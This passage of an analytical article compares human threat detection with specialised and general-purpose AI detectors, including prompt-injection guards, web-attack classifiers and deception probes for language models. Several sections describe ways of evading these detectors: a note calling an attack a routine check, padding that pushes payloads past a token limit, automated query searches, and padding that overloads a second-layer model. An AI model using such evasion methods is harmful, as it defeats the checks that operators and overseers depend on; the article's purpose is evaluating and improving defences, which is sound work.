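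Experiments on visual search had found the opposite. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping pictures of objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers objected that people had often seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit, and showed that people could catch such slips when allowed to correct their last answer. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, note that hasty key presses have not turned out to explain the effect in general.

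Lyu and colleagues also found a reason why the two lines of research disagree. In the face and dot experiments, nobody told the participants whether their answers were right. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had people judge 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after the first 200. They then calculated two standard measures for the 51 people they kept in the analysis:

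d′ = z(recall) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(FPR)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, is how well someone separates targets from everything else. The second, c, is the criterion, which works like a detector's threshold. For an invented person whose d′ is 2, moving the criterion has these effects:

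| c | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

When blue dots became rare, people who got feedback became stricter about answering "blue" (c rose), so they missed more blue dots. People without feedback became less strict (c fell) and raised more false alarms. The ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed about the same in both groups. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they rarely answer "blue" any more, assume they have become too strict, and correct for it, while people with feedback become stricter because they see that most of their mistakes are now false alarms.

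The effect that Levari and colleagues described did not always appear. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the test with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had just finished the round with feedback showed no such shift in the round without it. In another team's study, professional fingerprint examiners who received feedback missed more matches when matches were rare. Without feedback, their judgements did not shift in either direction. It is therefore uncertain whether specialists expand their idea of a threat as threats become rare.

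Becoming stricter as targets become rare isn't always a mistake. To keep the total cost of errors low, a person should flag an item when

P(evidence | threat) / P(evidence | harmless) > [(1 − p) / p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. If both errors cost the same, the evidence must favour a threat by more than 1 to 1 when half the items are threats, and by more than 99 to 1 when 1% are. A volunteer who misses more tools at 1% may simply be making fewer errors overall. But if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, as it might with a bomb or a tumour, the requirement at 1% goes back to 1 to 1. A screener who has become stricter is then making a costly mistake.

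The habit is hard to break. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, which included making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. This also produced more false alarms, as we would expect if it mainly shifted people's criterion for reporting a target.

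### Missing what they weren't looking for

A detector can do well on familiar attacks and badly on a new family of attacks. People show a milder version of this when some targets are rarer than others. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that, among players searching for 78 kinds of illegal item, the chance of spotting an item rose with the logarithm of how often it appeared. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

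In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people looked for two types of target. The total number of targets stayed the same while the mix changed, and people missed more of whichever type was rarer. General boredom can't fully explain this difference. People seem to give less attention to what they seldom find, even when they find plenty of other things.

People miss vaguely defined targets more often than specific ones. In *How did I miss that?*, 12 volunteers searched for particular objects and for anything in certain broad categories, a task meant to resemble a radiologist's. When four fifths of the targets were particular objects, the volunteers missed 5% of those and 37.5% of the category targets. When the two kinds were equally common, they missed 9% of the particular objects and 23% of the category targets. An instruction to report "anything suspicious" alongside a list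 of known threats may therefore protect less than it appears to.

Radiologists can overlook even a large object that doesn't belong in a scan. In a 2013 experiment, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in CT scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, into the last scan. Twenty did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such research, calls the experiment perhaps the best-known study of its kind in radiology.

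The experiment is weak evidence against specialists, though, because none of the 25 untrained people who took the same test noticed the gorilla either. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, got a result closer to the popular idea that experts have narrow vision. Professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a gorilla hidden in a fingerprint when it was large. Robson and Tangen don't consider this a flaw, because the gorilla was mostly irrelevant to matching the prints and experts learn to filter out irrelevant detail.

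That defence also applies to a detector with a deliberately narrow scope, such as Prompt Guard 2. People who rely on the expert or the detector need to know whether anyone else is checking for what falls outside its scope.

### Does knowing the subject help?

The studies so far mostly compare specialists with beginners. Comparing specialists with well-informed people from other fields would be closer to comparing specialised detectors with general-purpose ones. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) makes such a comparison. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They were hardly any more accurate within their own fields than outside them.

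Tetlock's better-known finding is that experts who combined many ideas and readily changed their minds, whom he called foxes, made better forecasts than hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea. This doesn't mean that generalists beat specialists, because someone who has studied a single country for 30 years can still think like a fox. Only the first finding concerns breadth of knowledge, and it shows that specialists had no advantage, not that they did worse. Forecasting politics years ahead is also a very different task from judging whether an email contains an attack.

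Daniel Kahneman, a critic of expert intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters and other professionals with good intuition, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The situation must offer cues that are consistently related to the outcome, and people must have enough practice with prompt, clear feedback to learn them. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political forecasting doesn't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold, and the overconfident investigators are an example of this.

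When police judge confessions, both their cues and their feedback can mislead them. Averted eyes, for instance, are not a valid cue. Kassin and colleagues cite a review of 60 cases of proven or probable false confessions, in which courts convicted 73% of the defendants who went to trial. An investigator who believed one of those confessions would have taken the conviction as proof of being right. The self-training jailbreak detector has a similar problem when it misclassifies entirely new attacks and then trains on those errors.

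An operator's feedback is also selective if analysts review only the inputs that a detector flags, because they discover its false alarms but not its misses. Corrections based on those reviews will push the detector towards flagging less, even if it already misses too many threats.

Prompt feedback made Lyu and colleagues' volunteers miss more of the rare targets. Kahneman and Klein were concerned with learning to tell cases apart, which would raise d′, but in Lyu and colleagues' experiments feedback mainly moved the criterion. To get both effects, a workplace might insert test cases with known answers into an analyst's normal work. Lyu and colleagues discuss this for medical scans, though they point out that nobody yet knows how such occasional feedback affects people.

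### Where the comparison breaks down

A detector with fixed weights and a fixed threshold gives an input the same score whatever came before, so it doesn't become stricter or more lenient as threats become rare. Levari and colleagues' experiment therefore can't explain why such a detector flags harmless prompts about security. Suppose a detector and an analyst both have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% when half of all cases are threats. If the share of threats falls to 6%, the detector's precision drops from 95% to 53%, only because threats are rarer. If the analyst also starts to see threats in ambiguous cases, and her false positive rate doubles to 10%, her precision drops to 36%.

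In both of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people also answered faster when targets were rare, and with feedback they missed some targets that were perfectly clear. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people were trading accuracy for speed. A detector does the same calculation on every input, so its misses need another explanation, such as a training set that lacked the attack.

Human specialists and AI detectors are most alike in relying on learned cues that don't work on the cases in front of them. But the human studies provide little evidence about whether broad training would help. Kassin and colleagues compared investigators with students who had no training in the task, and none of the studies trained one group of analysts narrowly and another broadly, then tested both on a new threat. The analogy is a reason to test broad and narrow AI models against each other, but it doesn't show which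 will do better.

Unlike a standard two-class detector, an analyst can also ask for more information or admit that a case is unfamiliar. People don't always use these abilities well. In Kassin and colleagues' first experiment, confidence and accuracy had a slight negative correlation (−0.23), so people's doubts did not help them identify their mistakes. Their paper also cites evidence that people who question a speaker judge the speaker's honesty no better than people who only watch.

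Outside evidence probably helps more than a longer look at the same person or text. An investigator can check a confession against DNA, and a security analyst can look up who sent an email and what the recipient's computer did next. Kassin and colleagues' participants had only the recordings and had to answer "guilty" or "innocent" every time. Experiments like this resemble a text classifier's working conditions, so they probably underestimate how well an analyst can judge with access to records and permission to say "I don't know".

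## Do general-purpose models detect threats better than specialised ones?

The experiments on people left it unclear whether broad training helps with new threats, but researchers have compared broad and narrow AI models more directly. A general-purpose model has no labelled examples from the task, so it can't learn shortcuts from them. It relies on earlier training on a wide range of text, which may cover attacks that the developer of a specialised detector never collected.

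The argument for a specialised detector is that labelled examples show what harmless data look like in a particular application and what the operator counts as a threat. A small detector trained on them can be fast and accurate on known threats, with few false alarms. The arguments for specialised and general-purpose models can both be right, since the first is mainly about known threats and the second about new ones. The choice depends on how many false alarms an operator can accept, and on whether the "new" threat was really absent from the general-purpose model's training data.

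### Web attacks without training examples

Kisielewicz and colleagues tested general-purpose models on the same held-out web attacks that their trained detectors often missed. Most of the general-purpose models were decision models, which read an input once and return a probability for each possible answer to a question. The main question was "Does this HTTP request attempt to attack, exploit, probe or abuse the web application?"

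The company TypeSafe makes one of these models, Jev, and doesn't disclose its size. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, makes Clef (27 billion parameters) and Clef-flash (9 billion). The researchers also tested Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open language model, and the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of hand-written detection rules. They used harmless requests to set each threshold, but trained none of these systems on the task.

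The table shows the lowest and highest share of attacks that each system escalated across the seven families when it was allowed to escalate 5% or 0.1% of harmless requests.

| System | Trained on the other six families | 5% limit | 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | No | 98–100% | 82–97% |
| Clef | No | 98–100% | 68–91% |
| Clef-flash | No | 68–97% | 8–63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 82–96% | Not tested |
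| Core Rule Set | No | 81–100% | 46–100% |
| ModernBERT | Yes | 56–100% | 6–100% |
| Character strings | Yes | 3–94% | 0–94% |

At the 5% limit, Jev and Clef escalated at least 97.6% of the attacks in every family. At the 0.1% limit, Jev escalated 82% of the path traversal attacks, while ModernBERT escalated 6% in its best training run for that family. But ModernBERT beat Jev on command execution (94% to 88%) and Shellshock (100% to 91%), although it had trained on neither. A specialised detector can therefore do better on a new family if it is similar enough to known ones.

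The small model Laya gives a more controlled comparison, because the researchers tested it before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it escalated 7% to 23% of the attacks in each family at the 5% limit. When it was fine-tuned on six families and tested on the seventh, it escalated 32% of the traversal attacks and at least 93% of the attacks in every other family. Specialised training made Laya better even at detecting attack families it hadn't trained on.

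Fine-tuning also made Laya's mistakes more confident. The fine-tuned model gave 76% of the traversal attacks a probability below 0.05, while the original gave none a probability that low. This only weakly favours the original, whose scores barely separated attacks from harmless requests.

### Had the models seen these attacks before?

The attacks came from public lists, and none of the makers fully documents its training data, so Jev and Clef may have trained on these same attack strings. The results could overstate how well these models would handle a kind of attack that nobody has written about, though that may not matter to an operator who only wants protection from known attacks.

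An attempt to get around this used T0, a language model trained before the Log4Shell flaw became public in December 2021. T0 usually rated even cross-site scripting and SQL injection attacks as less suspicious than harmless requests (AUROC 0.19 and 0.23), so it was too weak for the test to be informative.

A June 2021 release of the rule set was tested in its default configuration against the later Log4Shell attack. It blocked every attack placed in a request's parameters, because a rule written for shell commands happened to match. It blocked only 2% of the same attacks placed in headers, which that rule doesn't check.

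Of 423 more recent exploits, for flaws from 2025 and 2026, Jev escalated 98% at the 5% limit, Clef 97% and Qwen2.5-7B 82%. ModernBERT averaged 68% over seven versions, each trained on six of the seven older families. Qwen's result is useful because the model came out in September 2024, before any of the dated exploits.

Only nine of the exploits that the researchers collected were for flaws published after Jev's release. Jev escalated all nine, while ModernBERT and the rule set each escalated about six. Clef escalated four of the five exploits for flaws published after its own release. These numbers are too small to show much. A detector that catches two thirds of such exploits would catch all nine about 2.6% of the time, so Jev's true rate could be well below 100%. All nine also belonged to known types of attack, so they did not test whether the models can detect new types.

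### Requests with the attack removed

Jev and Clef also flagged many harmless requests that looked like exploits. The researchers gave these systems the 62 exploit requests and a harmless copy of each, with a legitimate value in place of the attack. Training on older exploits had made ModernBERT flag 89% of the harmless copies, but the version in this table was not trained on any older exploits.

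| System | Exploit requests escalated | Same requests, attack removed |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 100% | 37% |
| Clef | 98% | 27% |
| Clef-flash | 90% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 2% |
| Core Rule Set | 74% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 67% | 1% |

Jev does respond to the attacks, since it scored every exploit request above its harmless counterpart. But the random strings and administration addresses in the requests also seem to have raised its scores. The researchers had set its threshold using ordinary browsing, where these are rare, so part of Jev's success on the exploits comes from recognising unusual requests. Qwen2.5-7B did best when measured by the gap between the two columns, which was 82 points compared with Jev's 63.

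Some attacks contain nothing unusual. An authentication bypass, which gets an attacker past a login, can look like an ordinary password reset, and only the application's state shows that it is illegitimate. Jev escalated 86% of authentication bypasses, while ModernBERT escalated 15%. Jev escalated at least 96% of every other type of exploit.

### Learning what harmless data look like

The trained detectors did much better than the general-purpose models on the older benchmark, from 2007. At the 5% limit, Jev escalated 10% of held-out LDAP injections, which are attacks on directory searches, Clef escalated 15%, and ModernBERT escalated all of them. The trained detectors were helped by a cue that most attack families in the benchmark share, but the general-purpose models also had a problem with the benchmark's harmless requests.

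Those requests were synthetic and contained a lot of attack-like noise. Jev gave 91.8% of them a score above 0.5, compared with 0.6% of real browsing requests. Raising the threshold enough to pass 95% of the harmless requests also let many attacks through, including 90% of the LDAP injections, 47% of the path traversal attacks and 19% of the cross-site scripting attacks. ModernBERT had trained on similar requests and learned to treat the noise as normal.

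Something similar can happen on a real website. Among 21 sites with at least 50 harmless test requests each, Jev escalated no requests to 11 of the sites, but it escalated 88% of the requests to one site whose software kept sending a stray pair of curly brackets. A few labelled examples from that site would probably have been enough to train a detector to ignore the brackets.

In *COGNIT-Guard*, Chen (2026) found a larger effect with questions about Chinese law and business regulation. Many harmless questions in this field mention crimes, for example when someone asks whether posting a certain slogan is illegal. Chen tested a version of Laya with 322 million parameters on 238 harmless prompts and 369 that broke the rules. It flagged 85 of the harmless prompts (35.7%) before tuning and one (0.4%) after tuning on similar prompts.

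Chen also tested the models on 2,100 general safety questions in Chinese, on subjects such as offensive language and mental health. The table's recall figures for these questions are calculated from Chen's counts.

| | FPR, legal | Recall, legal | FPR, general | Recall, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, untuned | 35.7% | 84.6% | 24.7% | 30.0% |
| Laya, tuned on legal prompts | 0.4% | 98.4% | 27.0% | 24.1% |
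| Laya, tuned on legal and general prompts | 0.4% | 99.7% | 19.8% | 34.4% |
| Word-based classifier, trained on legal prompts | 5.9% | 96.2% | 38.0% | 35.6% |

The word-based classifier, a set of decision trees, had nearly as high a recall as the tuned Laya on the legal prompts, and far fewer false alarms than the untuned Laya. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having examples from the right field. The 0.4% false alarm rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 238 harmless prompts. Chen's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 2.3%.

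Tuning Laya on legal prompts cut its accuracy on general questions from 60.3% to 56.8%, which Chen describes as a drawback of specialisation. Adding 458 general examples to the training data raised accuracy to 65.1%. But two thirds of the general questions were safe, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 67.0%. The untuned Laya was only slightly better than guessing on these questions, and the version tuned on legal prompts flagged a larger share of the safe questions than of the unsafe ones.

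The untuned Laya is therefore a poor representative of general-purpose models. But a larger model isn't always better without tuning. Chen's other untuned model, which has 8 billion parameters, flagged 90.3% of the harmless legal prompts. Training a small added component for a few seconds cut that to zero, and the model then classified 98.4% of all the legal prompts correctly.

### Asking a model or training a probe on it

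Fomin compared probes that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with the same model acting as a general-purpose judge. For the judge, he prompted the model to say whether an input was safe. He also ran two specialised detectors, Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3.

A fair comparison needs equal false positive rates. For each competitor, Fomin set the probe's threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of harmless prompts as the competitor did. He always tested the probe on a dataset he had left out of its training. The table gives the share of each kind of attack that each system caught. Indirect injections are instructions hidden in material such as emails, code or tables.

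| System | FPR | Indirect injections | Jailbreaks | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% | 36.7% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 20.5% | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 27.4% | 28.9% | 97.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 60.4% | 55.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 4.4% | 7.1% | 60.0% | 85.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 67.0% |

Fomin's summary is too broad in putting the probes ahead of all three systems on both indirect injections and agentic attacks, where the injection is in a tool's output. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught more indirect injections than the probe. The probe did beat the judge on agentic attacks, 94.5% to 21.5%, but neither guard model could be tested on them because they can't represent tool data.

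Llama Guard 3 and the judge both caught more harmful requests than the probe, so the probe's advantage depended on the type of attack. Llama Guard's developers trained it to recognise harmful requests. A chatbot like the judge may also have had a lot of training in refusing direct requests for harm but much less in noticing an instruction hidden in an email.

The judge's performance depended heavily on its prompt. Fomin tested four prompts on a smaller set of indirect injections and harmless texts, and the judge caught between 11% and 93% of the injections. It caught 93% when told to act as a security analyst, but it then also flagged 18.9% of the harmless texts, including 91.1% of one collection of emails. With the best usable prompt, which included three worked examples, it caught 46% of the injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%. The probe caught 68.2% at almost the same false positive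 rate, so the activations evidently contained information that the model did not use in its answers.

Another disadvantage, according to Fomin, is that a judge's threshold can't be adjusted, because the judge outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". Kisielewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probabilities that Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the words "yes" and "no". Fomin's judge, with 8 billion parameters, is also small by current standards, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest general-purpose models.

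Specialised detectors differ from each other at least as much as they differ from the judge. On Fomin's data, ProtectAI's detector caught 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts, while Deepset's caught nearly all the injections but flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a 2024 benchmark of 18 defences, found that performance varied greatly with the style of jailbreak, and that simple baselines were competitive with many of the most advanced defences on unfamiliar attacks. The paper attributes this to the narrow range of jailbreaks used to develop the defences.

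### One deception probe or several?

Developers of specialised detectors also have to decide how narrow to make them. Natarajan and colleagues wrote a pair of honest and dishonest instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair. They tested the probes on ten datasets of a language model's honest and deceptive answers.

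The standard probe, trained with a general instruction to be honest or deceptive, had a mean AUROC of 0.689. A single replacement probe, chosen for doing best on small samples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

The larger gain depends on already knowing which probe to use. The researchers ran every probe on every dataset and reported the best, which an operator can't do without labelled examples of the deception in question. Taking the best of 16 results also inflates the score, because some probes will do well by chance.

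When a dataset was split in half, the probe that performed best on one half also performed best on the other in 45% of cases. A randomly chosen probe would come first in 6.25% of cases, so the differences between probes are at least partly real.

In another test, the researchers generated a new dataset for each type of deception and used the probe meant for that type. This is closer to what an operator could do, because it requires knowing only the type of deception. The matching probe beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases but was among the best three in only 8.

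Most of the benefit came where the standard probe was weak. On questions that pressured the model to lie, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697, while on a simpler test it went from 0.984 to 0.985. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe trained on outright lies did not. The researchers suggest that the standard probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

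An operator who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect could run all 16 probes and flag any answer that triggers at least one. If each probe had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, this would flag about 15% of honest answers. The real figure would probably be lower because many of the probes give similar scores. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them most and choose probes to match, but probes chosen this way would give little protection against kinds the organisation hadn't thought of.

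### Text written to fool the model

A general-purpose model that follows instructions may also follow an attacker's. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added a note to each attack claiming that the request was a routine check, the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B escalated fell from 88% to 23%. The note did not reduce the share that ModernBERT or Jev escalated. However, adding about 3,000 characters of padding before the attack cut the share ModernBERT escalated from 93% to 43%, because it processes only the first 512 tokens.

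Anyone can send queries to a public model, so an attacker can keep editing a request until it passes. The researchers automated this and got 43% of 99 attacks past Jev within 300 queries each. But Jev's answers vary, and when they sent the successful requests again, it escalated them 60% of the time. They got 26% of 72 attacks past Clef within 150 queries, and those attacks kept working because Clef gave the same answers every time. Operators can train a detector on their own traffic and keep it private, which makes this kind of search harder. The researchers didn't run the search on their trained detectors, so it isn't clear how well those would have held up.

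### A cheap detector in front of a broader one

Running a broad model on every input can be expensive. For a website with ten million requests a day, Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that Jev would cost about $93,000 a year and Clef about $614,000. Jev took 300 milliseconds to answer, much of it network delay, while ModernBERT took 21 milliseconds on a laptop. Many systems therefore run a cheap detector first, which forwards only some inputs to a broader model.

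If the first layer closes an attack as harmless, the second never sees it. The recall of the whole system is

recall = (share of attacks forwarded) × (share of forwarded attacks caught)

Suppose the first layer forwards 60% of a new kind of attack and the second catches 99% of what it receives. The system catches 59.4%, and even a perfect second layer would raise that only to 60%. (If the first layer can also raise alarms itself, those catches come on top.)

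Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this by putting different first layers in front of Jev. Each first layer forwarded the 20% of traffic it scored highest, and the whole system could escalate 5% of harmless requests.

| First layer | Held-out path traversal escalated |
|---|---|
| None (Jev examines everything) | 99% |
| Core Rule Set | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Character strings | 19% |

Adding Jev behind the character-string model helped little, because most traversal attacks never reached Jev. The rule set was a much better first layer for these attacks and would cut spending on Jev by about four fifths. But with the rule set in front, the system escalated only 73% of the recent exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The rule set gave 80% of the authentication bypasses a score of zero, which most harmless requests also received.

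The first layer of Chen's system is a word-based classifier that estimates the probability p that a prompt breaks the rules. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. If its confidence is at least 0.70, the classifier's decision is final. Otherwise, the prompt goes to the tuned Laya. This works if the classifier has low confidence on the prompts it gets wrong. But if it gives a new kind of attack a probability of 0.02, its confidence is 0.98 and the attack passes without being checked by Laya.

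In a live test with 130 prompts, the classifier settled 123, and the layered system made one mistake. On a larger set of 635, the layered system classified 97.3% correctly, while Laya alone got 98.9%. The layered system was also slower, averaging 41.6 milliseconds, because the classifier took 38.9 on an ordinary processor, while Laya took 21.8 on a specialised chip. Its benefit was leaving the specialised chip free for other work.

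Another option is to run two detectors on every input and escalate it if either gives it a high score. An attack then has to get past both. But each detector also adds false alarms, so both need higher thresholds to stay within a fixed limit on how many harmless requests are escalated. Kisielewicz and colleagues tested three pairs of models, and no pair caught significantly more held-out attacks than its better member alone.

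An attacker can also overload the second layer with harmless requests. Clef escalated 97% of harmless requests after the researchers added about 3,000 characters of padding. If the second layer could examine ten requests a second, about ten padded requests a second would fill it, whereas it would take about 200 ordinary ones. The rule set escalated no more than 5% of the padded requests.

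## How can these failures be found before deployment?

Detectors are usually tested on examples set aside from the training sources, which reveals few of the failures described so far. A developer can find most of them before release, but only by running several different tests, because a detector can pass one and fail another.

| Failure | Test that can reveal it | What the test can't show |
|---|---|---|
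| The detector recognises the collection an input came from | Leave a whole dataset out of training | Whether the cause is a shortcut or an unfamiliar kind of attack |
| It flags harmless inputs that resemble attacks | Hard benign inputs from sources that supplied no training data | How common such inputs are in real traffic |
| It reacts to the setting of an attack | Clean twins of the attacks | How it treats harmless inputs unlike any attack |
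| It misses new kinds of attack | Hold a family out of training and threshold setting | How many attacks it will miss in the next new family |
| The test data give away the label | Train a classifier that can't see the attack | Giveaways inside the attack itself |
| It goes out of date | Train on earlier data and test on later data | Changes that haven't happened yet |
| It raises more false alarms than planned | Count flags on fresh harmless inputs at the chosen threshold | How many attacks it misses |

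### Can a classifier pass without seeing the attack?

Before testing any detector, a developer can check the test data by training a simple classifier on everything except the part of each input that makes it an attack. This classifier cannot detect attacks, so its AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it is much higher, something else in the data predicts the label, and a real detector could rely on it too.

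Kisielewicz and colleagues ran this check on the open-appsec web data, where every attack arrived in the same bare request. Their classifier saw each request's method, content type, host, path and parameter names, but not the parameter values, which held the payload. Its AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.496 after they moved the payloads into real browsing requests. They also had to drop harmless requests that had no parameters, because every attack now had at least one and a detector could have recognised any request without one as harmless.

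A result near 0.5 rules out only clues in the data the classifier was given. This classifier was given no payloads, so it could not reveal the unusual encoding that explained much of the character-string model's success. A high result casts doubt on the test but, as with Kale and Vishwanath's probes, doesn't prove that a detector uses the clue. The check isn't possible for attacks such as authentication bypasses, where the whole request can be the attack, leaving no separate part to hide.

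The label can also leak through features that seem reasonable. Alboushy, Jafar and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems*, trained classifiers on 46,454 security events from a deliberately vulnerable web shop. A script simulated ordinary customers from one network address, and each class of attack came from its own address. They labelled the events by address and time. They withheld the address from the classifiers but included a summary of the last 30 events from it, including how many requests had failed and which known attack techniques had appeared.

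For four types of tree-based classifier, this summary raised F1, averaged over attacks and normal events, from about 0.705 to between 0.947 and 0.967. The summary may have captured how attackers behave over time, as the researchers intended. But each address produced only one class of event, so a summary of its recent history could also reveal that class. The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and they call their scores an upper bound. The standard remedy is to leave one address at a time out of training, but here that would remove a whole class of attack, so they would first need to record several independent sessions of each class.

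Some faults in a dataset show up only when someone reads the examples. SR-BH 2020 is a public collection of requests to a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attackers. Kisielewicz and colleagues found that 503,747 of its 542,991 distinct requests came from one client, which had run an automated vulnerability scan. Of that client's requests labelled normal, 46.1% carried an attack payload, compared with 2.8% for the other clients. A detector that correctly flagged these mislabelled requests would have appeared to raise false alarms, so the researchers didn't use the collection.

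They also found that an early version of their exploit test had mistakenly counted some plain page requests as attacks and replaced parts of some payloads with random text. Jev escalated 88% of the exploits in that version and 98% in the corrected one.

Arp and colleagues had earlier listed pitfalls of this kind in security research that uses machine learning. One of them, spurious correlations, covers what Kisielewicz and colleagues found in the open-appsec data.

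### Testing on later data

Alboushy and colleagues divided their events between training and test sets at random. They recorded only one session for each class of attack, so events from the same session ended up in both sets. A deployed detector wouldn't have labelled examples from the attack it was currently facing. Their argument that the split doesn't leak information holds only for the summaries, which look only at earlier events and contain no labels, just as they would in use.

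A time-ordered split avoids this problem. The developer picks a date, trains the detector and sets its threshold using only earlier data, and tests it on later data. The attacks and the harmless inputs should come from the same period. If the attacks date from 2023 and the harmless prompts from 2026, a detector could tell them apart by the products people mention.

Pendlebury and colleagues showed in *TESSERACT* (2019), an older source for time-ordered testing, how experiments that ignore time inflate the results of malware classifiers. In both Canale's malware test and Piet and colleagues' jailbreak test, which were time-ordered, detectors got worse within a year. Such a test covers only the changes during the test period, so a detector can look more durable than it is if little changes in those months.

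The full title of *TESSERACT* refers to bias "across space and time", where bias in space means an unrealistic mix of malware and harmless programs. Alboushy and colleagues' data have such a mix, since only 13.7% of the events were normal. Their combined system caught 98.4% of the attacks in the test set and flagged 12 normal events, about 1% of the normal events. With so many attacks in the test, more than 99% of its alarms were true. If attacks made up 0.1% of events, about 9% of its alarms would be true at the same error rates.

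A test set with one attack per thousand inputs would usually contain too few attacks to measure recall, so it is easier to measure recall and FPR separately and then calculate precision for several plausible base rates. Scores that look like probabilities also need to be adjusted for the base rate. Kisielewicz and colleagues scaled their scores as if attacks and harmless requests were equally common. On that scale, a score of 0.9 means a probability of only about 0.9% if one request in 1,000 is an attack.

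Correcting for the base rate doesn't help if the harmless sample is unrealistic. Alboushy and colleagues' normal events came from a script that made random requests to the shop, so real customers might set off the detector more or less than 1% of the time.

### Memorised prompts or harder ones?

A guard model might do well on a public benchmark because its developers trained it on the same prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model overfitted to public benchmarks, perhaps because its training data included them, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

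The public set also had a larger share of harmless prompts, about 38% compared with about 7% (10 of 145) in the new set. A guard that passes nearly everything gets nearly all harmless prompts right, so its accuracy would be lower on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts in both.

Recall doesn't have this problem. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but the overall figures are enough for an estimate. Young's counts by source add up to 100 more prompts than the stated total, so the estimates below use the counts by category, which imply 800 harmful and 500 harmless public prompts. The ranges allow for every possible result on the 10 new harmless prompts.

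| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but the change in the mix of prompts can explain the whole drop, because the model caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B did get worse, since the share of harmful prompts it caught fell by more than 50 points.

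That fall could also have happened because the new prompts might be harder even for a guard that had seen neither set. Young describes the public prompts as openly harmful, while the new ones present a harmful request as something like academic research or corporate security testing. Young also wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to work. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of the paper's examples of a new prompt asks about protection against social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access), and many operators would want a guard to allow that question.

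Young's two sets cover only public prompts in a direct style and new prompts in a professional style. To separate memorisation from difficulty, a developer could also write new prompts in the direct style and reword the public prompts in the professional style. If a guard catches the public direct requests but misses new ones worded just as directly, it has probably memorised the benchmark or something close to it. If it catches both kinds of direct request and misses only the professionally worded ones, the wording is the more likely cause.

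Young also concludes that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B generalised best, because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points, and suggests it may be a better choice where operators expect new attacks. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set. A detector that guessed at random would show no drop in accuracy, so the size of the drop means little without the recall on new attacks.

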